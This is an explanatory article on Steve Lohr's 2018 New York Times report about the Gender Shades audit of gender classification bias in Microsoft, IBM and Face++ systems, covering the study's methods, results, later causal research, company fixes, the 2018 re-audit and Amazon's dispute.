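# Steve Lohr's 2018 New York Times report on the Gender Shades study of bias in facial analysis

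## How the Gender Shades study was done and what it found

On 9 February 2018 The New York Times published Steve Lohr's article "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". It reported on a study by Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, who did the work as a graduate student at Stanford and had since joined Microsoft Research. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) used 1,270 photographs of politicians to test three commercial systems that guess whether a face is male or female. The systems mislabelled between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and almost none of the lighter-skinned men.

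### Four tasks that share a name

News reports often use "facial recognition" to mean any task that software performs on an image of a face. The broader term for these tasks is facial analysis, and much of the later argument about the study comes from failing to distinguish between them.

Detection determines whether a picture contains a face, and the other tasks depend on it. Gender classification, the task Buolamwini and Gebru tested, labels a detected face "male" or "female" without identifying the person. Verification compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification compares one photograph with a whole gallery, as when police look for a suspect. The MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* page makes the same distinctions. Only verification and identification are face recognition in the strict sense.

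Face recognition could put an innocent person under suspicion through a false positive, which is a declared match between two different people. A classifier that labels a woman "male" makes a different kind of error, because it doesn't confuse her with anyone else. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) describes an experiment in which Qiu and colleagues checked whether the same photographs cause errors in both tasks. Photographs with a wrong gender label were less likely than others to be involved in a false positive, but more likely to be involved in a failure to match two pictures of one person. A gender error rate is therefore a poor substitute for a false positive rate.

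Buolamwini thought the result had a bearing on face recognition. She argued in the MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* that developers build facial analysis and face recognition software with the same data-driven techniques. That is a good reason to test face recognition, but it can't replace the test.

### What was known before

Researchers already had evidence of unequal accuracy from *Face Recognition Performance* (Klare, Burge and colleagues, 2012), which tested six face recognition algorithms on photographs sorted by sex, race or ethnicity, and age. The three commercial algorithms and two that involve no training matched women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30 less accurately than others. The results for the two untrained algorithms are evidence against explaining the gap by training data alone. But when the team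 trained the sixth algorithm on only one racial or age group, its accuracy on that group rose.

The main source on gender classification was the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests vendors' face software on government photographs. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms*, Ngan and Grother (2015) ran nine algorithms on about 950,000 visa and police pictures. The best one labelled 96.5% correctly. All nine were less accurate on women than on men, by 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points, and less accurate still on older women, with accuracy between 53.8% and 84.1% for those aged 71 to 80. Most of the algorithms were least accurate on people from Taiwan and Japan, where they mislabelled men more often than women. Ngan and Grother wondered whether longer hairstyles and scarce facial hair might explain this, but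 did not test the idea. Buolamwini and Gebru pointed out that the comparison by country included no African or Caribbean countries.

The benchmarks (fixed sets of labelled images on which developers test their systems) were also unbalanced. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of celebrity pictures that was the standard test for face recognition, was by one estimate 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One research team had reported 97.35% accuracy on it without breaking the result down by race or sex.

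Buolamwini became interested in the subject when commercial software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. She later ran her profile picture through four facial analysis demos. Two found no face and the other two got her gender wrong, according to the MIT Media Lab.

### The photographs, the labels and the three systems

To measure errors on darker-skinned women, the researchers needed enough photographs of them. One author labelled two existing benchmarks by skin type and found few darker-skinned women. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government set, and 86.2% of Adience, a set made for gender classification. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, or about 22 of 500 people.

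Buolamwini and Gebru built their own dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), from the official portraits of members of six national parliaments. Politicians are public figures with known identities, and government websites post their photographs under permissive licences. The portraits are also easy to analyse, with a steady pose, even lighting and a neutral or smiling expression. The researchers chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden) because they ranked high for the share of women in parliament and their populations are near opposite ends of the range of skin colour.

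Choosing African and Nordic parliaments made the contrast in skin type sharp, but it also made skin type in the PPB almost coincide with continent. By the paper's percentages, about 570 of the 589 darker faces came from the African parliaments. Skin type therefore also almost coincides with anything else that differs between African and Nordic politicians, such as hairstyle, make-up, face shape or the habits of the official photographer.

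Gender Shades classified faces by skin type rather than race because people within one racial category can have very different skin, and the categories themselves vary between countries and over time. Cameras register skin type, and manufacturers have tended to calibrate default camera settings for lighter skin, which gave the researchers a specific reason to suspect that skin type affected accuracy. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, six types that dermatologists devised for judging the risk of sunburn, and called types I to III "lighter" and IV to VI "darker". Grouping the types reduces the effect of small labelling errors, which are likely when somebody judges skin from a photograph. Gender Shades acknowledges that the scale is coarse at the dark end.

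Three annotators, including the two authors, labelled every portrait for gender and skin type, and a board-certified surgical dermatologist assigned the definitive skin types. The annotators judged gender by name, title and appearance, so the labels "male" and "female" record how a politician's gender is perceived. "Gender Shades" calls the binary reductionist but uses it because all three companies' systems did.

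The researchers tested systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. Microsoft and IBM had large market shares and offered public demonstrations; Google had no public gender classifier at the time. The researchers included Face++ because earlier work had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries tend to do better on their own populations. In April and May 2017, they sent the portraits to each company's API, the interface developers use to submit images to a model and receive its answers. They saw no code or training data. This kind of outside test, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs, is called an algorithmic audit.

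### The results of 2017

The table gives the share of faces that each system labelled wrongly. The group sizes follow from the percentages in the paper.

| System | All faces (1,270) | Darker women (271) | Darker men (318) | Lighter women (296) | Lighter men (385) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

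IBM's system was 87.9% accurate overall, which means about 154 errors. It misclassified the gender of about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women (34.7%), along with about 38 darker-skinned men, 21 lighter-skinned women and roughly one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up a fifth of the benchmark but accounted for three fifths of the errors. Sampling error could shift their error rate by about six percentage points in either direction, which is far too little to close the gap with the other groups.

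The single accuracy figure also depends heavily on who is in the test. If IBM's four error rates had stayed the same but the faces had matched the proportions of IJB-A, where lighter men are 59.4% of the people, overall accuracy would have risen to about 95%. The women the software handles worst would hardly have affected the score.

The MIT Media Lab reports that two of the three systems had error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% for women with the darkest skin (type VI on the Fitzpatrick scale), close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

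The paper seems to have swapped the names of two measures, the "positive predictive value" (PPV) and the "true positive rate". It defines the error rate as one minus the PPV, which ordinarily means the share of faces labelled female that were women. But its PPV figures behave like the share of each group that the system labelled correctly, which is how Ngan and Grother define accuracy. For Face++, the paper gives a PPV of 78.7% for women and 99.3% for men, and weighting those by the numbers of women and men yields 90.1%, in line with the printed overall figure of 90.0%. Buolamwini's master's thesis, *Gender Shades* (2017), confirms this. It reports that Face++ gave the label "female" to 78.62% of the women and 0.88% of the men. That is about 445 women and 6 men, so the real PPV of the label was 445 out of 451, or 98.7%. The paper prints almost that number, 98.9%, as the "true positive rate".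 The swap doesn't affect the error rates in the table, provided they are read as the share of each group given the wrong label.

The paper's 6.0% error rate for Face++ on lighter women looks wrong. Combined with the 0.8% rate for lighter men, it should give about 3.1% for all lighter faces, but the paper lists 4.7%. The thesis lists 9.86% for lighter women, which fits the 4.7% total. Darker women have by far the highest error rate with either figure.

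A smaller complication is that faces the software failed to detect apparently did not count as errors, so the counts above are approximate. Buolamwini gives some of the rates as shares of "detected females", and Face++'s 28.21% error rate for Rwandan women corresponds to 11 errors among 39 faces, although the benchmark has 45 Rwandan women.

### Was it the photographs, or the skin?

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and more uniform in pose, so poor image quality might have produced the gap in error rates. The South African results help test that explanation, because the country's 437 portraits had resolution comparable to the European ones and the most consistent pose and lighting of any country, and its parliament had both darker and lighter members. Microsoft mislabelled 23.8% of the darker women there, Face++ 36.0% and IBM 33.1%, while none of the three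 made an error on the lighter women. There were only about 27 lighter women, so a true error rate of one in ten could easily have produced no errors, but even that rate would leave a large difference. Microsoft made no errors on South African men of either skin group.

This counts against image quality as the main cause, but it does not isolate skin colour. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that darker skin alone "may not be fully responsible for misclassification", because it may go together with face shapes or ways of displaying gender that were rare in the training data. The thesis contains very weak evidence for this. Among the 15 darker women in the Nordic parliaments, Microsoft and Face++ made no errors and IBM made two, but Buolamwini warned against relying on such small groups.

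The authors expected higher error rates on everyday photographs than on official portraits but did not test this. They left detection, verification and identification for future work.

### Later experiments on the cause

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, tested the role of skin tone directly. The team, mostly at IBM Research, assembled its own approximation of the PPB, with 1,204 portraits from the same parliaments. IBM's classifier, as available in August 2018, labelled 82.5% of the darker women correctly and at least 98.5% of every other group. The researchers then changed the brightness of the skin in the photographs without altering other features. Lightening the 212 darker women corrected 5 labels with a simple brightness shift and 9 with a more realistic method. Darkening the 296 lighter women caused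 no new errors with the simple shift and 2 with the realistic method.

They concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. That slightly overstates the result for the darker women. Only about 35 of the 212 were mislabeled to begin with, so lightening the skin corrected somewhere between a seventh and a quarter of the errors, though most remained.

Muthukumar and colleagues next examined hair length. In these portraits, 72% of the darker women had short hair, compared with 46% of the lighter women. The classifier was right about 92% of darker women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair. For lighter women, the figures were 99.5% and 90%. Hair length clearly mattered, but on these figures, if the darker women had had the same mix of hair lengths as the lighter women, the fifteen-point gap would have narrowed by only about four points. The researchers also trained new classifiers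 on faces cropped to leave out the hair, and the disparity remained. One of these classifiers got 66.3% of darker women right, compared with 80.6% of lighter women and 91.5% of darker men. When they searched for the smallest parts of a face that were enough for the label "female", they found the lips, eyes and cheeks. They suspected that the results were influenced by make-up in the celebrity photographs used for training and by differences in facial structure between women of European and African descent.

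Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, reached the same conclusion about skin but a different one about hair. They worked at Amazon Web Services, which has a commercial interest in the subject. They generated artificial faces in matched sets of eight, so that the same face appeared with light and dark skin, shorter and longer hair, and male and female features. Human raters supplied the correct answers. After removing children, teenagers and images that looked fake or ambiguous, they tested two research classifiers on the remaining 5,335 faces. Both classifiers had shown the familiar pattern of errors on a copy of the PPB. On the artificial faces, short hair raised the error rate for women, while changing skin tone made no consistent difference. Their explanation is that hair length and skin colour are correlated among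 the women of the PPB, so a bias linked to short hair looks like one linked to dark skin.

Balakrishnan and colleagues describe weaknesses in their own method. Their image generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, which could make dark-skinned women easier to label. They also tested no commercial system. The cropping experiment shows that a gap can arise without any information about hair, but a classifier may still use hair when it is visible, so hair and facial features may both contribute.

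The 2017 error rates are valid whichever feature caused the errors, since a Senegalese legislator labelled "male" is misclassified whether the cause was her haircut or her cheekbones. But the cause affects how to fix the problem. An engineer who attributes the PPB results to skin colour would add photographs of darker-skinned women to the training set, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding more short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

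## What the February 2018 article reported and how it framed the bias

Steve Lohr had covered technology, business and economics at The New York Times for more than twenty years, according to his World Science Festival speaker biography, *Steve Lohr*. He was on the team that won the 2013 Pulitzer Prize for Explanatory Reporting, and his book *Data-ism* (2015) is about data science and decision-making. He had also reported on the US government's antitrust fight with Microsoft, one of the three companies in the study, according to Edge's *Steve Lohr*. The account of his article below is based on other people's summaries and commentary, not its full text.

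Those summaries give the same main figures. Kadlec, a web developer who commented on the article, repeats each company's error rates for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. IAPP's digest for privacy professionals, *Researcher finds facial recognition accuracy varies by skin color, gender*, also gives the group sizes. Like MIT News's notice of the article, it quotes Buolamwini: "You can't have ethical A.I. that's not inclusive."

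The figures match the paper, but some shorter accounts left out detail. IAPP gives only the 35% rate for darker women. Gizmodo, in its own report on the study, wrote that "the software" got dark-skinned women wrong 35% of the time. That was true of IBM and Face++, but Microsoft's error rate was 21%, and the pooled rate for all three systems was about 30%.

### A planned release

On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the paper to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii with the company names removed. Lohr's article appeared 52 days later, on 9 February 2018, and was among the first public mentions of the study. The MIT Media Lab's web entry for Buolamwini and Gebru's paper is dated 4 February. Lohr named the companies and linked to the published paper, which also named them. A video, charts and a website accompanied the launch. The conference talk followed on 24 February, at a meeting of researchers,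 companies and policymakers on fairness and accountability in computing.

Buolamwini and a colleague later described this sequence as a coordinated bias disclosure. They adapted the practice from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. The prospect of publication makes the flaw harder for the maker to ignore. In their version the flaw is bias, and Lohr's article marks the end of the private stage, when the companies' names became public.

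Publicity was part of the study's method. Earlier audits had often kept vendors anonymous, which put no pressure on them, or had tested only one company. Buolamwini and her colleague argued that naming several competitors at once gives each a reason to act before the others do and makes press interest more likely.

This limits what the article can add as evidence. Nothing in the accounts of the article suggests that the researchers controlled what Lohr wrote, and they applied the term "coordinated bias disclosure" only afterwards. But the error rates he reported were the researchers' own, and nobody outside the project yet had their labelled set of photographs, although the paper contained enough information to rebuild it. Citing both the paper and the article therefore means citing one measurement twice. IBM researchers provided a second measurement when they assembled their own version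 of the benchmark and found a similar gap in August 2018.

Lohr's main source was also a campaigner. In written testimony to a House of Representatives committee, Buolamwini (2019) introduced herself as the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which she set up after her experience with the white mask. By then she had told that story in opinion pieces for Time and The New York Times and in a TED talk with over a million views. She had an interest in how people received the result, just as the companies did in playing it down. That is a reason to look closely at the step from the error counts to a general claim about facial recognition, but little reason to doubt the counts themselves, which anyone could check by rebuilding the benchmark.

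### The headline and the numbers

The headline, "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy", is close to literally true of the results, since all three systems mislabelled fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. But most readers will also take it to mean that the software recognises people and that it works badly for everyone who isn't a white man.

The study tested gender classification, not face recognition. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, NIST's report on its tests of face recognition across demographic groups, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained that people had widely cited studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition algorithms that those studies never evaluated. A gender classifier assigns a single photograph to one of two built-in categories. A recognition algorithm, which has no built-in information about particular people,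 converts each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. A threshold then determines whether the pair counts as a match.

New Scientist made the same substitution in its headline, "Face-recognition Software is Perfect – If You're a White Man". *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), Qiu and colleagues' report on their experiment, cites both headlines as examples of articles that discuss gender classification but "make broad statements about face recognition technology in general". The Times article evidently did explain the task somewhere, because summaries by IAPP and NIOT Princeton, a local community group, both mention it. Gizmodo made the distinction in its opening sentence with the words "when identifying gender". The broad usage has continued. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF,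 criticised a later Times story for it, and ITIF's *Stop Blaming Facial Recognition for Workplace Surveillance* (2026) still objected to the catch-all use of the term.

The broader wording has some justification. MIT News explained in its story on the study that the three products were general-purpose systems that could also match faces, and that the same biases "probably" affected their other tasks. Gender classification was convenient to test because it has only two answers, so errors are easy to count. Buolamwini and Gebru open their paper with the danger that a false match from security footage could lead to a wrongful accusation, so a journalist who connected the result to face recognition was following their lead. However, the headline omits the qualifier "probably", which fairly described what was known in February 2018.

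The word "white" is a smaller distortion. The researchers did not record anyone's race, but about 321 of the 385 lighter-skinned men sat in Nordic parliaments, and most readers would call nearly all of them white. The word is more misleading in what it implies about everyone else. For example, the benchmark included no East Asian country, so it offers little evidence about how the three systems performed on East Asian men.

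The headline also fit some systems better than others. Face++ mislabelled about two darker-skinned men and three lighter-skinned men, which is effectively a tie, so "if you're a guy" would have described it better. Microsoft got only about five of the 296 lighter-skinned women wrong. The headline fit IBM best, because its error rate was 0.3% for lighter-skinned men and at least 7% for every other group.

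The overall gaps show the same differences between companies. For Face++, the gap was 20.6 percentage points between women and men and 11.8 between darker and lighter faces. Skin type made the larger difference for the other two companies. Microsoft's gap was 12.2 points by skin type and 8.1 by gender, and IBM's was 19.2 by skin type and 14.7 by gender. A headline that mentions both race and gender at least reflects the study's main idea of examining the two together.

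Darker-skinned women fared worst on every system, and no other group did as well as lighter-skinned men across all three, so the table supports the disparity in the headline. It would have been more exact to write that software for guessing gender fails most often on darker-skinned women, which names the people with the problem instead of those without it.

*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) quotes the article as saying "the darker the skin tone, the more errors arise". This is true of the overall results, since all three systems did worse on darker faces than on lighter ones, but it isn't true of men on Face++. Readers could also easily take the line to mean that darker skin itself causes the errors, but later experiments in which researchers lightened or darkened the skin in photographs give little support for that.

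### The training-data explanation

Much of the coverage attributed the errors to companies training the software on too many white men. Kadlec wrote that the results shouldn't surprise anyone when developers train algorithms on "a poorly constructed data set", and repeated an estimate that one widely used set was more than 75% male and more than 80% white. The Economist suggested that the bias probably came from the companies' training data, according to MIT News's summary. The World Economic Forum stated this explanation without qualification when it republished MIT's story on the study under a new headline, *AI facial recognition works better for white skin* (2018), which continues "because it's being trained that way".

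The data set in Kadlec's example appears to be Labeled Faces in the Wild. Buolamwini and Gebru discuss it as a benchmark, and their study found imbalances in benchmarks. An unbalanced benchmark can explain why a company fails to notice that its product works badly for some people, but not why the product works badly for them.

The study had no information about the training data, and Buolamwini and Gebru raised gaps in it only as a possibility. The companies' documentation contained "no mention of what training data was used". None of the three companies reported results on any existing gender benchmark, so even their use of the unbalanced test sets is a guess. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) lists this kind of black-box testing among the limitations of the early research.

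Imbalanced training data was a reasonable possible explanation for the bias. Buolamwini and Gebru describe one way an imbalance can arise unintentionally. Researchers often build large collections of faces by running a face detector over images from the web and keeping whatever it finds. If the detector misses darker faces more often, the collection ends up with fewer of them. If developers gathered a training set this way, it would have the same defect. The single-group training experiment by Klare and colleagues also pointed towards training data as a cause.

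The paper also contains a possible explanation besides training data, but it received much less attention. A gender classifier typically calculates a score for each face and labels it "male" or "female" depending on which side of a cut-off the score falls. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that the companies chose the cut-off and that customers couldn't change it. Face++ labelled about 93 darker women "male" but only about two darker men "female". A different cut-off might have corrected some of the women's labels without any new training photographs, though with more mistakes on men. Nobody outside Megvii, the company that makes Face++, could tell how many labels would have changed, because Face++ returned a label without a score.

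Later work on face recognition also suggests that simply balancing the training data is an incomplete remedy. In *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero and colleagues trained the same kind of network on datasets of equal size but with different shares of men and women, then tested it on police-style photographs. When trained on equal numbers of men and women, the network was 99.2% accurate on white men and 97.5% accurate on white women. Training only on men lowered accuracy for white women to 94.9%, while training only on women raised it to just 97.7% and lowered accuracy for white men to 90.9%.

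The training data clearly mattered, but training on equal numbers of men and women did not produce equal accuracy. These experiments concern a different task and varied gender, not skin type, so they can't establish what went wrong in the three commercial classifiers. They do show that "it's being trained that way" was too confident. In February 2018, the evidence supported the claim that the companies had sold products with very unequal error rates and had not published tests that would have revealed them.

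### Earlier stories about biased software

Reporters had been writing about such failures for years, often after a user posted one online. In December 2009, two co-workers made a video in which an HP webcam followed a white woman's face but not her Black colleague's, and HP responded with a software fix. In June 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas", and Google apologised. Such cases prove that a failure can happen, but not how often it does or whether a rival's product would have done better. A company can also deal with the example that embarrassed it and leave the rest alone.

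Two investigations in 2016 went much further. For "Machine Bias", published on 23 May, ProPublica analysed scores from COMPAS, a program courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among people in a Florida county who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score. ProPublica had tested a named product, but only one, and its maker disputed the choice of measure.

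"The Perpetual Line-Up", a report by Clare Garvie and colleagues at Georgetown University, dealt with face recognition itself. As Buolamwini and Gebru summarise it, a year-long investigation of 100 police departments found that at least 117 million Americans were in law enforcement face recognition networks, and that police were more likely to subject African Americans to searches. Garvie and colleagues measured who was exposed to the technology and drew on earlier studies for its accuracy. Readers who remembered their report had good reason to worry when they saw "facial recognition" in the Times headline two years later, though the new numbers were about a different task.

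Gender Shades tested products from three named companies on the same photographs and the same four groups, so the companies could be ranked by their results for the people they served worst. NIST's larger 2015 comparison had left out African countries. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women was about 14 points lower than IBM's on identical portraits, so the difficulty of the photographs could not plausibly account for all of IBM's errors. Microsoft had the best overall score of the three, but it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

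## How the companies responded

IBM had the highest overall error rate of the three companies and was the quickest to answer. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, said he replied to Buolamwini's email "pretty much right away" (O'Brien, 2019, *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*). His team already had a new model when the study came out. He told the MIT Media Lab that they had trained it on half a million images and used a different neural network. He said the work had taken eight or nine months and that the model wasn't "specifically a response to her paper". Counting back from February 2018, the work would have started in May or June 2017, around the end of the researchers' tests and half a year before they told IBM about the results. In a written reply, which Buolamwini and Gebru posted on the project's website, IBM also said the work had taken nine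 months and promised to release the new service within weeks.

Microsoft first told the researchers that it had "already taken steps" to improve accuracy, without naming any. On 26 June 2018, it announced a new version of its gender classifier. The company said that error rates had fallen by up to 20 times for darker-skinned men and women, and by nine times for all women. Its engineers had expanded the training and test sets, begun collecting more photographs with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier itself. Ece Kamar, a Microsoft researcher, called this mainly a technical challenge and thought it was harder to know when to step in if a system reflects the biases of the society that produced its data.

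Megvii, the company behind Face++, said little in English. Buolamwini had not heard from it by 6 February 2018, and a year later it did not immediately answer O'Brien's messages. The chief executive of Kairos, a small face recognition company that the study had not tested, wrote about the findings for TechCrunch and described having a personal stake in the problem as a minority founder.

### The re-test of August 2018

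These statements turned out to be poor evidence of how the products performed. On 21 August 2018, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, of the University of Toronto, ran the parliamentary portraits through the then-current versions of the three systems. They also tested Kairos, because it had engaged with the study, and Amazon's Rekognition, because Amazon was promoting it to police. The table shows their results, published in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between a system's highest and lowest group error rates. Some of the August rates were calculated by subtraction, using the changes they reported.

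| System | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Error on darker women, August 2018 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.52 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.71 | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.50 | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37 | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Megvii, which had said the least, reduced its error rate on darker women the most, by 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's error rate fell about fourteenfold, so the claimed reduction of "up to 20 times" is believable as a best case. IBM had been first with a new model but still mislabelled about 46 of the 271 darker women. Kairos mislabelled about 61 and Amazon about 85, which was roughly three quarters of all Amazon's errors. All five systems had their highest error rate on darker women and their lowest on lighter men.

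The other groups lost almost no accuracy. The only error rate that rose was Face++'s for darker men, from 0.7% to 1.3%, or about two more faces. The re-test also weakens the idea that the African portraits were simply too poor to classify, because Microsoft and Megvii now got nearly all of the photographs right, and they were the same ones used in 2017.

### IBM's 3.46% and the auditors' 16.97%

IBM had tested its new model on its own reconstruction of the benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women, about a tenth of the 2017 rate. Buolamwini and Raji found a rate of 16.97% for the same group.

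Most of the difference probably comes from a confidence threshold. A classifier gives each answer a confidence score, and IBM counted only answers that scored above 99%. The auditors took whichever label had the higher score, with no minimum. Wrong answers tend to have lower scores, so a high threshold removes many of them from the count.

An error rate for answers above a threshold means little without the share of each group that falls below it. By a rough calculation, starting from 46 wrong answers and 225 right ones, IBM could reach 3.46% only by discarding at least 38 answers, even if all of those were wrong. That would exclude at least 14% of the darker-skinned women. IBM tested a different set of photographs, so the real number may differ.

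When IBM's own researchers tested the August 2018 classifier on their separate reconstruction of the benchmark, described earlier, it misclassified 17.5% of darker women, almost exactly the auditors' figure. A threshold is reasonable in an application that can leave the gender field blank, but a developer who needed an answer for every face would have had an error rate much closer to 17% for this group.

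### Did the study cause the improvements?

Buolamwini and Raji argue that naming companies worked, because the three named in the original study had improved while the two newcomers still had error rates like those of 2017. The comparison is suggestive but weak. There were only two newcomers, chosen for particular reasons, and nobody knows how they would have scored in 2017. Amazon's 31% error rate might have been a large improvement or no improvement at all.

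IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice of 19 December 2017 (22 December according to Buolamwini's project page). Microsoft followed 189 days after the notice, and Megvii 190. IBM's release came two weeks after the Times article, far too soon for the article to have prompted the work, and by Puri's account even the private notice came too late to have done so. Microsoft and Megvii released theirs more than four months after the article, but they had received the notice seven weeks before it, so the effect of the publicity can't be separated from the effect of the notice from the timing alone.

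Microsoft's announcement is the best evidence that the study mattered. In it, the company linked to the Gender Shades project and presented the update as an answer to "recent concerns" about the same groups the study examined. Megvii's update came one day after Microsoft's. The timing fits the theory that rivals named in the same study push each other to improve, though a new classifier takes more than a day to build. The study more plausibly influenced how IBM tested and presented its model than whether IBM built one.

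IBM changed its training data and its neural network together, and Microsoft did the same with its data and classifier. Neither company showed how much each change contributed, so the fixes don't prove that unbalanced training data caused the original errors.

The companies may also have improved their systems only on the Gender Shades benchmark. They didn't have the benchmark, but they could rebuild it from the paper, as IBM did. A system fitted to those parliamentary portraits could score well on them and still fail on other photographs. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested systems on a different set in October 2019 and found accuracy gaps in gender classification of 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon. The gap was 19.10 points for Clarifai, which no one had audited before.

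So the gains extended beyond the portraits, but they may have been limited to classifying gender. When the same team tested how well software guessed people's ages, it found gaps of around 29 points. Companies seem to have fixed what outsiders had measured, which is a good argument for audits but also a warning that passing one may not show how well the software does on other tasks.

### Amazon's objections

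Amazon was the only one of the five companies to attack the research. According to O'Brien, Buolamwini had emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in the summer of 2018. When the re-test came out in January 2019, Matt Wood, general manager of artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services, called it misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He added that the researchers had not accepted Amazon's offers to collaborate.

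Wood's main complaint was that people were drawing conclusions about face recognition from a test of facial analysis. He wrote that the two features use completely different technology and training data in Rekognition. About two dozen AI researchers answered Wood in an open letter that April. VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* summarises their argument that bias in one task is "cause for concern in the other" because many specialists regard the two as closely related and developers can train facial analysis models on face recognition data. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a recent winner of the Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon. Gebru signed too, so the group wasn't wholly independent of the study.

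Both sides were partly right. Wood was correct that a 31% gender error rate doesn't show how often Rekognition would match the wrong person. The experiment by Qiu and colleagues supports him on this, since it linked wrong gender labels to missed matches, not false ones. But that link also means the two tasks are related. The evidence in early 2019 supported "cause for concern" but not much more. NIST published direct tests of face recognition across demographic groups that December.

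Wood also objected that Buolamwini and Raji had not stated a confidence threshold, and wrote that police should use 99%. But that recommendation was for matching suspects' faces, and the auditors had tested gender labels, so Wood was mixing the two tasks, which was his own complaint about the audit. The only police client Amazon had acknowledged, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, also used no threshold, according to Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon's Face Recognition Tool Undermined by Its Only Known Police Client*. A spokesperson for the office told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold."

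The sheriff's office used Rekognition to find the most likely matches among roughly 350,000 mugshots. Without a threshold, such a search can return candidates even when the right person isn't in the collection. Chris Adzima, an analyst at the office, told O'Brien that the software's bias did not affect police action because a human made the final decision. That safeguard depends on officers being willing to reject every candidate. The open letter warned of automation bias, the tendency to treat a computer's answer as more reliable than it is.

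Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* gives Buolamwini's side of the threshold dispute. She argued that a system can give a wrong answer a high confidence score, and that users often keep the default settings. She also pointed out that studies of facial analysis often leave out faces the software never detected. That criticism is fair, but her own re-test left them out too.

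Wood's objection about the version tested was stronger, because Amazon had updated Rekognition in November 2018, after the August test and before publication. Buolamwini replied that some customers keep using old versions and asked how many had switched. The half-point gap in October 2019 suggests that Amazon's software had improved by then, but it doesn't invalidate the August result, because Amazon was selling that version when the researchers tested it.

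Amazon's counter-evidence is hard to assess. The company tested the new version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found "no significant difference" in gender classification. Wood gave no error rates and no results by skin type, and did not make clear whether this test used a threshold. He also reported a face recognition test in which Amazon compared parliamentary photographs with a million other faces and got no false matches at 99% confidence. A strict threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more true ones, and he didn't report how many it missed.

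An outside test of the current product would have helped settle the matter. *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing* (Buolamwini, 2019) advised Amazon to submit its models to NIST. Wood said the company would welcome working with NIST, but that nobody could download Rekognition and test it outside Amazon's cloud.

### More faces, without consent

The companies that explained their improvements all stressed better training data, which meant more photographs of people's faces. Sumagaysay (2018) reported in *Less biased facial recognition* that in June 2018 IBM promised researchers two new collections, one with more than a million images and the other with 36,000 faces divided equally by ethnicity, gender and age. Early the next year IBM released the Diversity in Faces dataset, which VentureBeat covered in *IBM releases Diversity in Faces, a dataset of over 1 million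 annotations*. Puri told O'Brien that IBM's exchanges with Buolamwini had informed the dataset.

IBM took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where users had posted them under Creative Commons licences. Those licences allow other people to reuse a photograph, but they don't show that the person in it agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset, and most users could hardly have foreseen that use. Raji and colleagues describe how audits can harm the people they are meant to protect. If software fails on darker-skinned women because developers have too few pictures of them, the obvious fix is to collect more, and the women whom the software served worst then give up the most privacy.

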